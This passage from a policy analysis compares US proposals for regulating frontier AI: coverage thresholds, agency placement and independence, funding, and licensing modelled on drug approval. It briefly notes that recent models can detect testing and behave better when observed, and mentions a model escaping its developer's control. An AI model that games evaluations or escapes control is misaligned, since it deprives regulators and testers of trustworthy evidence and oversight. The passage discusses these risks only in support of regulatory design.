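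David Sacks objects that a lower threshold would cover the wrong companies. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which also uses 10²⁵, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). On 30 November he added that leading models use roughly 10²⁷ operations, about 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

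Four days later, a disclosure from Anthropic weakened that comparison. Most of its 2026 models exceeded 10²⁵ operations by less than a factor of ten, and some of them had advanced the frontier. Sacks's figure may fit the next generation better. Nesov guesses that the model Anthropic plans to start training in January will use about 1.5×10²⁷ operations.

Sacks is right that a fixed computing threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper and more plentiful. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Data Insights* that the computing capacity of newly sold AI chips doubles every nine months. But Anthropic's June framework covers a company only if it also earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on research, and few start-ups do either. If the draft bill keeps that condition, it would still exclude most of the companies Sacks worries about, however cheap 10²⁵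 operations became.

### Testing what a model can do

A law could directly cover any model with dangerous abilities, as the June 2026 executive order does for hacking, instead of relying on proxies. Anthropic says a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models become cheaper to train.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are cautious about using capability tests to decide which companies to supervise. Researchers still disagree about which abilities and tendencies are dangerous and how to measure them. Dangerous abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to assess. And if finding one brings a company under supervision, the company has a reason not to look. Government testers could reduce this problem, but they would need access to models from companies the agency does not yet supervise. A capability test therefore works better alongside a simpler threshold than in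 place of one.

A law based on pretraining loss would miss the gains models make later in training. Pretraining loss is a score for how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so it measures the result of that stage rather than the computing that went into it. But as Kaplan points out, it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, where models learn much of what they can do in science and programming.

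### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would make the company the main target of regulation. Their sample wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to spend that much in the current one. Both invented developers would qualify, and nobody would need to know how many operations either had used.

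The case for supervising companies rather than individual models rests partly on risks that don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might own a highly capable agent with no dangerous biological knowledge and a weaker model that has it, and the two together could be more dangerous than either alone. It could also run hundreds of small models as a team. Rules that apply to each model separately would be poorly suited to these cases.

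One argument for supervising AI developers rather than individual models is that developers resemble banks. Regulators can approve drugs one by one because a drug doesn't usually become riskier after it leaves the factory. But a bank's failings can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so many of a bank's obligations depend on its size and nature. An AI service used by millions of people is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse it and its developer keeps changing it. Supervising the company also avoids arguments about when an updated model becomes a new one. The agency could require the developer to report regularly on any new abilities it finds in its models.

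One objection is that a company could evade supervision by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already disregard such divisions, and that evasion would be easy to spot among so few companies. The FRONTIER Act's rule on affiliates also disregards them.

A harder objection is that a cheap model from a smaller company could also be dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their approach would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread widely, but argue that the leading companies would still pose distinctive risks and need supervision. That is a good reason to regulate large companies, but it does not address a developer that spends $400 million and matches last year's best model. More efficient training will also make a spending threshold less effective, though probably more slowly than a threshold based on training compute,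 because a company at the frontier also pays for staff, experiments and failed runs.

The two approaches can be combined. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework already use both computing and money, but a company's finances matter only if it passes the computing test. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that a law could instead cover companies that meet any one of several tests. Covering any developer above either 10²⁶ operations or $1 billion in annual research spending would include A without lowering the computing threshold for small companies. It would also include some big spenders whose models were far from the frontier, which seems a tolerable error if their initial duties are light.

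### Open-weight and foreign developers

The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model covers closed and open-weight models alike, while the White House's August framework excludes open-weight ones. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a developer "deploys" a model when it lets others use, modify or copy it. Releasing the weights of an existing model can count as a substantial modification if the change calls for a new risk assessment.

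The text is less clear about companies that download a model and train it further. The operations count includes the original run, so a start-up that made small changes to someone else's model, trained with 10²⁶ operations, might count as having trained a frontier model. The start-up would usually fall in the bottom tier, but a clearer definition could remove the uncertainty.

The July bill applies to any developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would apparently include a Chinese company that sells access to American customers. But spending counts toward the higher tiers only if it also takes place in interstate or foreign commerce. American law generally uses "foreign commerce" to mean trade between the United States and other countries, so a Chinese laboratory's payroll in China might not count. Even if it did, American officials would struggle to collect a fine from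 a company with no staff or property in the United States.

This gap matters because the best open-weight models are not far behind. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that they trail closed models in cyber abilities by six to seven months, with GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai the strongest among them. Supervising American companies with closed models could therefore give defenders around half a year to prepare, but it would not stop people from eventually downloading models with similar hacking skills.

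Limits on open models have met strong resistance. When the Trump administration considered them in July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing them, which OpenAI and Google signed some days later. Anthropic did not sign, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), a hostile account of the company's position. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for dangerous models behind the frontier. They think strict rules on possessing such models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close international cooperation, so they favour heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure.

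### Who could change the thresholds

The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years and publish a decision on whether to raise them. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after the final rule.

A power only to raise thresholds protects small companies from an agency that wants to expand its reach. But it is hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement that the Under Secretary set thresholds that cover the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking account of more efficient algorithms. As algorithms become more efficient, a dangerous model takes fewer operations to train, which is a reason to lower the computing threshold.

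Anthropic proposes that an agency review the criteria at least once a year, with advice from industry, academics and civil society. It also wants safeguards against overly broad discretion. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a threshold based on company spending would need changing less often and would be easier for legislators without technical training to understand. Under the July FRONTIER Act, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵.

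## Where the agency would sit, who would run it and who would pay

The FRONTIER Act would put its Under Secretary in the Commerce Department, and the three December bills would each put their regulator there too. Other proposals would use the Energy Department, a new cabinet department or an independent body. The choice affects who appoints the agency's head, who can fire them and who can reverse the agency's decisions. The choice matters less than it did in 2023, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

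| Proposal | Location | Who chooses the head | Who can overrule the head | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal-Hawley framework (2023) | Independent body | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024) | New office in Commerce | President, with Senate consent | Commerce Secretary, on appeal | $50 million |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025) | Programme in Energy | No separate head; the Energy Secretary is responsible | President | No sum named |
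| Great American AI Act (June 2026) | CAISI, in Commerce | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, plus fees |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | Under Secretary in Commerce | Commerce Secretary | Commerce Secretary | No sum in the sponsors' summary |
| Sanders-Casar bill (September 2026) | New cabinet department | President, with Senate consent, as for other departments | President | No sum in the sponsors' summary |

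### Inside the Commerce Department

Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, the president would have nominated an under secretary with national security experience to lead the proposed office, and the Senate would have voted on the nominee. Eight agencies, including the NSA and CISA, would each have lent the office at least one employee for a year or more.

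The under secretary could have prohibited a developer from releasing a model. The developer could then have appealed to the Commerce Secretary, who would have had 90 days to confirm or change the decision "as the Secretary considers appropriate". A secretary friendly to the developer could therefore have allowed the release of a model that the office's specialists thought too dangerous. The bill gave nobody a way to appeal if the under secretary allowed a release.

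The Great American AI Act would have built on CAISI instead. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* points out that CAISI has no statute behind it, so a commerce secretary could close it without asking Congress. The draft would have established CAISI in statute, with a director appointed by the secretary. According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), it would also have taken CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST develops measurements and voluntary standards, whereas the new CAISI would have written binding rules.

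The AI Security and Innovation Act, a more modest bill, would write CAISI into law and slightly increase its funding. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that this legal status would help protect CAISI from political influence and attract staff. A secretary could no longer abolish CAISI, but could still replace its director or decide which tests came first. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports in June that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings (Office of Sen. Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). A statute would have prevented such an instruction only if it required CAISI to publish its findings.

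The FRONTIER Act would create a more senior post, an under secretary, without giving the Senate a vote on who fills it. Under secretaries usually need Senate confirmation, but the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* describes this one as an appointee of the Commerce Secretary. The Constitution allows this for officers who work under a superior's supervision. The secretary could fill the post without waiting for a divided Senate, but senators would have no hearing at which to ask the candidate about ties to AI companies. The Under Secretary would write the rules, receive incident reports and license private evaluators. Only the Commerce Secretary could order a developer to stop using a model.

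Bullock argues for Commerce mainly because it has decades of experience writing complicated regulations. He also wants the federal government to start building expertise now, since it can't do so in a few months once a crisis has begun. But he doubts that the department's current leadership would make the work a priority, because Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. In September, Lutnick co-hosted a G20 meeting whose members endorsed principles advising against new regulators specifically for AI, Forkast reported. Lutnick would choose the regulator's head under the FRONTIER Act.

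Bullock answers that even a neglected agency would leave legal powers in place for officials who later took the danger more seriously. This is a good argument for a bill that leaves state laws alone, but a weaker one for the June and July bills, which would have overridden state safety laws. Under those bills, a passive federal agency could have left the public less protected than before.

Commerce also exists partly to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict, because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. An AI supervisor in Commerce would need at least its own staff and a clear legal duty to put safety first.

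### The Energy Department or a new department

Hawley and Blumenthal's second proposal, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the Energy Secretary 90 days to set up a testing programme. The Department of Energy is a plausible choice because its laboratories design nuclear weapons, so they already employ scientists who can judge whether a model's answer would help someone build one and who have clearance to discuss it. But the department also works with AI companies on its own research, so it would be evaluating some of its partners.

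The bill does not specify a separate head or a budget for the programme, which would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Within 360 days, the secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which could include a new office or agency. In 2023 the two senators had wanted an independent body from the start, but by 2025 they were prepared to have models tested first and decide later which institution should oversee them.

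*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, would create a whole department. Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, unveiled it on 23 September 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Under the bill, a board of AI experts would give the department independent scientific advice but would have no power to make decisions.

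A department would have its own place in the cabinet, and no commerce or energy secretary could overrule it. But it would take time to build, and the bill would pause advanced AI development until the department had written its rules. A slow confirmation or a shortage of staff would lengthen the pause. Developers would have reason to object, though some supporters of a ban on superintelligence may not mind.

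Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill faces long odds in the Republican-controlled Congress. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but told Roll Call that he preferred a more measured approach. A separate House bill from June would create a Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence. AIP's page on that bill, *Department of Advanced Technology and Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), lists no cosponsors.

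### What remains of independence after Trump v. Slaughter

The 2023 Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed an independent body with strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, but didn't specify how its leaders would be chosen or removed. Independent regulators at the time were usually commissions, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The FTC has five members who serve seven-year terms. By statute, the president could fire them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

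In March 2025, President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of these failings. He told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, and on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, so officials who use that power must answer to the president, who must be able to remove them at will. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues them in federal court, all of which the Court regards as executive. The decision overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 case that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from at-will removal.

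The ruling directly concerns only the FTC, but Congress probably can't give similar protection to any commission that exercises executive power, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency that licensed models or fined developers would almost certainly be exercising that power. A board that only gave advice, like the one in the Sanders-Casar bill, would have a better chance of keeping fixed terms, though the Court declined to define where executive power ends.

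The Federal Reserve is the main exception so far. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court voted five to four against letting Trump remove Fed governor Lisa Cook while the case continued. DLA Piper (2026) explains that the majority thought the government was unlikely to win because the Fed belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power. The Court linked this to a distinct historical tradition going back to the First and Second Banks of the United States. An AI regulator has no comparable history. In her dissent in *Slaughter*, Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt.

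Congress could still use other protections. The Congressional Research Service lists Senate approval of appointments, rules on how many members must be present or agree before a commission can act, and procedures that an agency has to follow whoever runs it. If Congress created a five-member AI commission with three members from the president's party, and required four votes to block a model, those three would need at least one vote from the other party.

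But the president could fire both opposition members, leaving the commission with three votes, too few to block anything. The voting rule would therefore stop a president from using the commission to punish a disfavoured company, but it wouldn't force the commission to act against a favoured one. If developers needed four votes for permission to release a model, the same firings would hold up every company's releases. Such a rule would also work poorly in an emergency, when someone may have to decide within hours.

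An independent commission would still have some advantages over an office in Commerce. It would not report to a cabinet secretary, and its several members would discuss each decision and could publish dissents. However, in February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their significant draft regulations to the White House for review, which reduced their independence from the president.

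The Court did not decide whether a president can directly fire a lower-ranking officer appointed by a department head, such as the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary. This may not matter much in practice, because a president could tell the Commerce Secretary to fire the Under Secretary, and replace the Commerce Secretary if necessary.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, also warned that if Congress regrets giving an agency so much power, the president is likely to veto a bill to take it back, so Congress may need a two-thirds majority in both houses. An expiry date like the Risk Evaluation Act's seven-year limit avoids this problem, because the programme would end unless Congress acted to keep it, and a president couldn't preserve it with a veto. But an effective programme could also end because Congress failed to agree.

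### Rewarding and punishing companies

A president who controls the supervisor could use it to help friendly companies and hurt others. Delays could be enough, since a developer can lose its lead over a rival in a few weeks. A president might also object to what a model tells its users about politics. In July 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. A licensing agency could impose similar demands on models used by the public.

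The government's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 gives critics good reason to worry. Transformer reports that after the June export directive, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on restoring access to its models. Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, meanwhile pushed for demands friendlier to the industry. Such a company has to work out which officials have influence as well as what the law requires.

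Bullock draws the opposite conclusion from the same episode, that refusing to create an agency doesn't keep the president out of these decisions. The government acted without an AI law, using powers not designed for AI models, and gave the company no due process. A statute could limit the reasons for acting, require officials to put them in writing and let the company challenge them in court. The FRONTIER Act would also make its own procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

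I'd expect such limits to work better against punishment than against favours.

A company can sue if an agency order cuts it off from its customers, and a judge can check the order against the statute. But if the agency approves a favored developer's model too easily, or never inspects it, there may be nobody with legal standing to sue. Developers that will soon need another approval may also prefer not to sue.

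Congress can reduce the danger by limiting the grounds on which officials can block a model. The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act would have let the under secretary block one only over chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, so officials could not lawfully have blocked a model over its political answers. But a narrow list leaves gaps. This one didn't cover a model that escapes its developer's control unless the escape also created one of the listed risks.

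### Budget, fees and staff

CAISI's budget is small, though published figures differ. The *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), in which House members asked for more money, puts its latest allocation at $10 million. NIST's *Budget updates and discussion* puts it at $11 million and includes a plan to raise it to $28 million in the 2027 financial year. Trahan's office and IFP, a Washington think tank, cite $15 million, which IFP considers too little for the work CAISI already has.

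The Great American AI Act would have authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions Great American AI Act (discussion draft)* calls this an order of magnitude above CAISI's current funding, but it is a little under seven times as much. An authorisation only permits Congress to spend up to that amount, and Congress must then provide the money in a separate appropriations law.

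It seems unclear how much funding CAISI would need. In a House committee in summer 2026, Obernolte proposed an amendment to a different bill that would have raised CAISI's funding to $100 million. He withdrew it because he couldn't yet tell what the right figure was. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported it, FedScoop reported. The 2024 Senate bill had authorised $50 million for its office, but not as an annual sum.

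If each employee costs roughly $250,000 a year, including benefits and office space, $15 million pays for about 60 people and leaves nothing for computing. The June draft would have had CAISI test models, follow the progress of AI, write rules, receive incident reports, and license and oversee private evaluators. With $100 million, it could have employed about 300 people and had $25 million left for everything else. That would be a serious agency, but over three years it would have spent $300 million, while a developer in the FRONTIER Act's top tier spends at least $10 billion on AI. The sponsors' plan is feasible partly because private evaluators, hired by the developers, would do much of the detailed checking.

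Pay is a separate problem because federal scales stop at around $250,000, which the America First Policy Institute describes as a fraction of what industry pays even median AI talent. The General Schedule, which covers most civil servants, stops at a little under $200,000. The Great American AI Act would have let CAISI pay critical technical experts more than the General Schedule allows. The 2024 bill would have let the under secretary hire, pay and dismiss up to 50 people without following the usual civil-service law.

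Flexible hiring makes it easier to recruit engineers from leading developers, but if the rules on firing are also flexible, those engineers can more easily be removed for reaching unwelcome conclusions. Congress could allow higher pay while keeping ordinary protection against dismissal. That protection is less certain after *Slaughter*, which the Congressional Research Service thinks may also have implications for civil-service tenure.

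The June draft would also have let CAISI charge fees to private evaluators and large developers. Banks already pay for the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. If ten developers split the full $100 million equally, each would pay $10 million. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company that only just met the draft's $500 million threshold, and a much smaller share for Google.

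Fees spare taxpayers the cost of the agency and can rise as the industry grows. They could also make the agency less dependent on Congress's annual budget decisions, if the law let it keep and spend the money. The president could still fire its head. Companies that paid the fees might expect some influence over the agency, and if only a handful paid, it could lose a large part of its income when one failed or merged with another.

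### New York, Britain and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act puts its AI office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. The governor appoints the department's superintendent with the state senate's consent. The president can't remove the superintendent, since *Slaughter* concerns federal officers. The office can write rules and charge large developers for its costs, much as the department already charges financial companies. Bullock doubts that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as Commerce could. Unlike CAISI, however, the department has long experience of examining powerful, reluctant companies.

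Britain's testing body, the AI Security Institute, is larger than CAISI but has no legal power over developers and relies on them to share their models voluntarily. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so ministers control it, and its budget is about £66 million a year. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, and ministers later spoke of making the institute a statutory body. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, has proposed an AI Authority that would mainly coordinate existing regulators. A parliamentary committee called for an AI bill in September 2026, but the government had not introduced one by early December.

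The EU's AI Office has much stronger legal powers, although it isn't an independent agency either. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which takes the formal decisions. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can challenge these fines in the EU's courts. No single national leader can dismiss the office's head, but the Commission also negotiates trade with the United States and may hesitate to penalise an American developer during a dispute. The office depends on public money because the AI Act contains no supervision fee for model developers like the one the EU charges the largest online platforms under the Digital Services Act.

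## Licensing: official approval before release

A licensing law would require developers to get the agency's approval before releasing a frontier model, whereas today's arrangements are voluntary. The agency could then block a release without having to prove the model dangerous. Some proposals would also require approval before training.

Four American proposals come closest to licensing: the Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023, the Center for AI Policy's model bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act and the MONITOR Act. They differ on what needs a licence and who should check the evidence. The earlier ones also cover how a developer gets approval in much more detail than how it could lose that approval.

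### What a developer would apply for

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework would have licensed companies. Developers of sophisticated general-purpose models, or of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have had to register with the oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have needed programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting incidents. Governments license airlines in a similar way, mainly by checking whether the organisation is competent. The one-page outline doesn't specify whether a licensed company would need fresh approval for each new model.

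The Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation* (2024), a model bill offered to congressional offices to use whole or in part, went much further. *RTFB*, a section-by-section commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes four permits for a "high-concern" system: one for the hardware, one to train the model, one to possess its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and one to deploy it. Each permit would cover a particular model or collection of chips, so a substantial change would require a new application. Developers of specialised tools, such as those for weather forecasting or fraud detection, could use a form of less than two pages.

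Officials would have scored each application. To train a model, a developer would have had to predict its abilities, explain why they were safe, set a limit on computing and plan what to do if the predictions were wrong, including halting the training. To deploy it, the developer would have needed evidence that the model reliably behaved as intended, along with plans for monitoring it and shutting it down. Officials would also have considered the applicant's resources and reputation. thezvi objected that a developer could follow every rule and still have no right to a permit.

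The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, a U.S. Senate bill, would have required less. The government would have designed a test and the developer would have run it. The test would have measured how much a model added to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, compared with what someone could do without it. For example, a model that repeated a recipe a chemist could already find in a library would add little risk. The developer would then have sent officials the results and written notice that it wanted to release the model.

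Officials could have asked for more material, but the bill did not require them to repeat the test. A developer that tested carelessly, or trained its model to do well on that particular test, might therefore have passed. According to Hashim and colleagues, the MONITOR Act would assign the checking to independent verification organizations, which are private bodies that assess developers. In 2025, the Center for AI Policy similarly revised its model bill to require validation from independent auditors before a developer could receive a deployment permit. The revision also exempted developers that spend less than $1 billion on training.

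### Who decides, and what happens if they are late

The 2024 Senate bill would have let the new under secretary choose whether to review a model. A review would have had to finish within 90 days, and the developer would have heard the result within five days after that. If the under secretary found the risks "insufficiently mitigated", the office could have prohibited the release but would have had to explain why. The developer could then have requested another 90-day review and also appealed to the Commerce Secretary. A developer that tried both, one after the other, could have waited about nine months for a final answer.

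Strictly speaking, the bill created a veto rather than a licence, because it made it illegal to release a model that the under secretary had prohibited but not one that nobody had reviewed. It did not expressly require developers to wait for a review to finish, though the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. Without such a rule, a developer could apparently have published a model's weights the day after notifying the office.

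Drug law once had a similar gap. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected or extended the period. In 1960 and 1961, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the American market by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, which restarted the review period. Congress changed the law in 1962 so that companies needed the agency's explicit approval. A regulator could have used Kelsey's method under the 2024 Senate bill, because the bill's 90-day period began only when the under secretary accepted the developer's notice. The MONITOR Act, like the 1962 law, requires explicit approval.

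The Center for AI Policy's bill would have assigned each application to a randomly chosen panel of three officials, assisted by private technical experts. The panel was supposed to decide within 60 days, although the bill allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to meet that deadline. A rejected developer could have appealed to a permanent board, which could review the evidence afresh, and then to the courts. thezvi thought this was backwards because the bill gave companies several chances to overturn a refusal, even though its purpose was to prevent mistaken approvals.

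The Senate bill allowed up to 10 years in prison for knowingly releasing a prohibited model. The model bill's felony penalties, which covered training a model after a refusal, ranged from 10 to 25 years in prison.

### Conditions, renewal and revocation

The table compares the three earlier proposals. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approval requirement and its use of private verifiers, but not how long a licence would last or how an official could withdraw it.

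| Step | Blumenthal-Hawley framework | Center for AI Policy bill (2024) | Preserving American Dominance in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | The company | Hardware, training, weights and deployment | Nothing in advance, but officials can veto a release |
| Evidence | Working safety programmes | Plans and tests, scored by officials | Developer's results on a government-designed test |
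| Reviewer | Independent body with power to audit | Panel of three officials | Under secretary |
| Deadline | Not stated | 60 days | 90 days from accepted notice |
| Conditions | Keep the programmes running | Audits, computing limits, insurance and others | None |
| Renewal | Not stated | New permit after a substantial change | None |
| Revocation | Not stated | President can suspend permits in an emergency | None |

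Conditional approval matters because many models will be neither harmless nor too dangerous to release. Suppose a model is excellent at ordinary programming but could also help criminals break into hospital computer systems. An agency could approve it on condition that only vetted security teams use its full hacking abilities. The Senate bill gave the under secretary no explicit power to do this. The office might have achieved the same result, but slowly, by prohibiting the model and using its written explanation to tell the developer which restrictions would win approval the second time.

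The model bill was better suited to such cases. Its panels could have required outside audits, liability insurance, limits on computing, or attempts to break into the developer's systems. A deployment permit would also have named a group of users, so a developer could have started with a few hospitals or universities and applied for a wider permit after gaining some experience. thezvi suggested looser standards for such narrow permits, which would give companies a reason to begin with them.

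Requiring developers to renew their licences would help with dangers discovered after approval. If a licence lasted a year, the developer would have to return with evidence that its safeguards still worked against the latest attacks, whereas with a permanent licence, officials would have to notice the problem and begin proceedings themselves. The Senate bill set no expiry date for approvals and gave officials no way to withdraw them, so a model approved in January could have stayed on sale in December even if researchers had since found a simple way to get weapon designs from it. Officials would have needed a separate power to stop its use.

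Neither renewal nor revocation works well for open-weight models, because the developer can't retrieve the copies. By thezvi's count, such a model would fail five of the model bill's eight criteria for deployment, since its developer can't trace it, control access or shut it down. But the bill also required officials to weigh the benefits of open development and prohibited automatic refusals. It is hard to see how a panel could have followed both instructions for a model it thought highly dangerous.

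### Mandatory reviews that cannot refuse

Two other proposals would make government testing compulsory without letting the tester refuse approval. The U.S. Senate text of the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act bars developers from releasing an advanced system unless they take part in the Energy Department's testing programme. They would also have to hand over whatever the department asked for, including code, training data and weights. The programme would then give the developer a formal report on the risks and recommend ways to contain them, but the bill does not require a favourable report for release.

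A developer that cooperated fully could thus release a model that had done terribly in the tests. But the bill sets no deadline and doesn't say whether "participate" means that the tests must be finished. An energy secretary who read the word strictly could hold a model back for months by continuing to test it.

Under the bill, a developer that refused to take part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The 2024 bill set the maximum at that amount. A developer with $8 billion in annual revenue takes in about $22 million a day, so it could accept a $1 million daily fine to beat a rival. The department would also have to recommend licensing requirements, based on the test results, in its plan for permanent oversight.

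OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 more explicitly leaves the release decision to the company. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before public release, but only once it had enough staff and expertise. It could recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, and could then release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff, the developer could release the model without penalty.

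In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) doubts that such a review amounts to an approval requirement. It would work more like a well-funded government test team whose findings the company had to disclose. Publicity could still be effective, because a company that released a model days after officials had publicly warned that it could design pathogens would have trouble with customers and insurers, and in any later lawsuit. But Khan points out that neither embarrassment nor damages would undo a catastrophe.

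The deadline is a bigger weakness, because some models might be released untested when CAISI was busy, for example if six companies submitted models in the same month. Khan suggests replacing automatic permission with a limited extension, which would keep some pressure on the agency without rewarding developers for submitting models when they know it is overloaded. However, OpenAI's design does prevent a single official from deciding what the public may use, which Khan accepts as a legitimate aim. Anthropic took the opposite view eight days later and proposed testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed.

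### Academic blueprints and the comparison with drugs

Much of the case for licensing comes from *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, including researchers at universities, policy institutes and AI companies. They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation might act too late: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, including after release; safeguards on a deployed model are hard to make reliable; and the model can spread beyond its developer's control through theft or open release.

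Their plan had three parts: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and a way to make companies comply. Licensing was one option for the third part, alongside voluntary certification and a supervisor that could penalise violations. They thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might be excessive. Licensing also depends on the safety standards, because without them an official can only check whether the paperwork is complete.

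In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine the best-known comparison for AI licensing, which is drug approval. They use the term "approval regulation" for a system that requires certain experiments and makes permission depend on the results. A company must test a new drug on people in stages before selling it in the United States, usually starting with a small group and ending with hundreds or thousands of patients. Companies pay for these trials because they can't sell the drug without them. An AI licence could similarly make developers produce evidence that they would otherwise have little reason to collect.

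Carpenter and Ezell found several ways in which a simple copy of the FDA would suit frontier AI poorly. One is that a model is harder to define as a product than a pill, because developers keep changing it after release. This problem arose in the Center for AI Policy's bill, which required a new training permit for additional "features". thezvi found it unclear whether that included software built around an unchanged model.

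The harms are also harder to estimate. If one patient in 200 has a dangerous reaction to a drug, a trial with 3,000 patients will probably reveal it. Nobody can run a comparable trial of how often a model would help someone start a pandemic. Testers can check whether it gives useful answers about viruses, but they have to guess how many people would misuse those answers and whether they would succeed. Carpenter and Ezell call this deep uncertainty, where officials don't know the odds and may not know all the possible outcomes.

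A drug's side effects mostly fall on the person who takes it, who can weigh them against the disease, whereas an AI-assisted cyberattack hurts people who never agreed to use the model, and the damage can spread from one network to another. Responsibility for AI is also spread out, since one company may train a model, another retrain it, a third run it on its servers and a fourth build it into a product. A licence held by the first company would do little to control the other three.

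AI tests are also less informative than drug trials because recent models can sometimes detect that they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Another difference is that the FDA considers a drug's benefits as well as its risks, so it can approve a toxic treatment for a fatal cancer. The 2024 Senate bill instructed the under secretary to assess only whether the developer had done enough about the listed risks. A model that posed a moderate cyber risk but greatly helped hospitals find flaws in their own software would have received no explicit credit for that benefit.

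The comparison with drug approval is still useful for designing the steps of AI licensing. Staged drug trials resemble a limited release that expands as evidence comes in, and the FDA's monitoring of drugs already on sale resembles a duty to report new dangers. Carpenter and Ezell recommend learning from lighter forms of AI regulation and improving the tests before relying on approval. The Risk Evaluation Act broadly follows that order.

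### How many safe models would a review stop?

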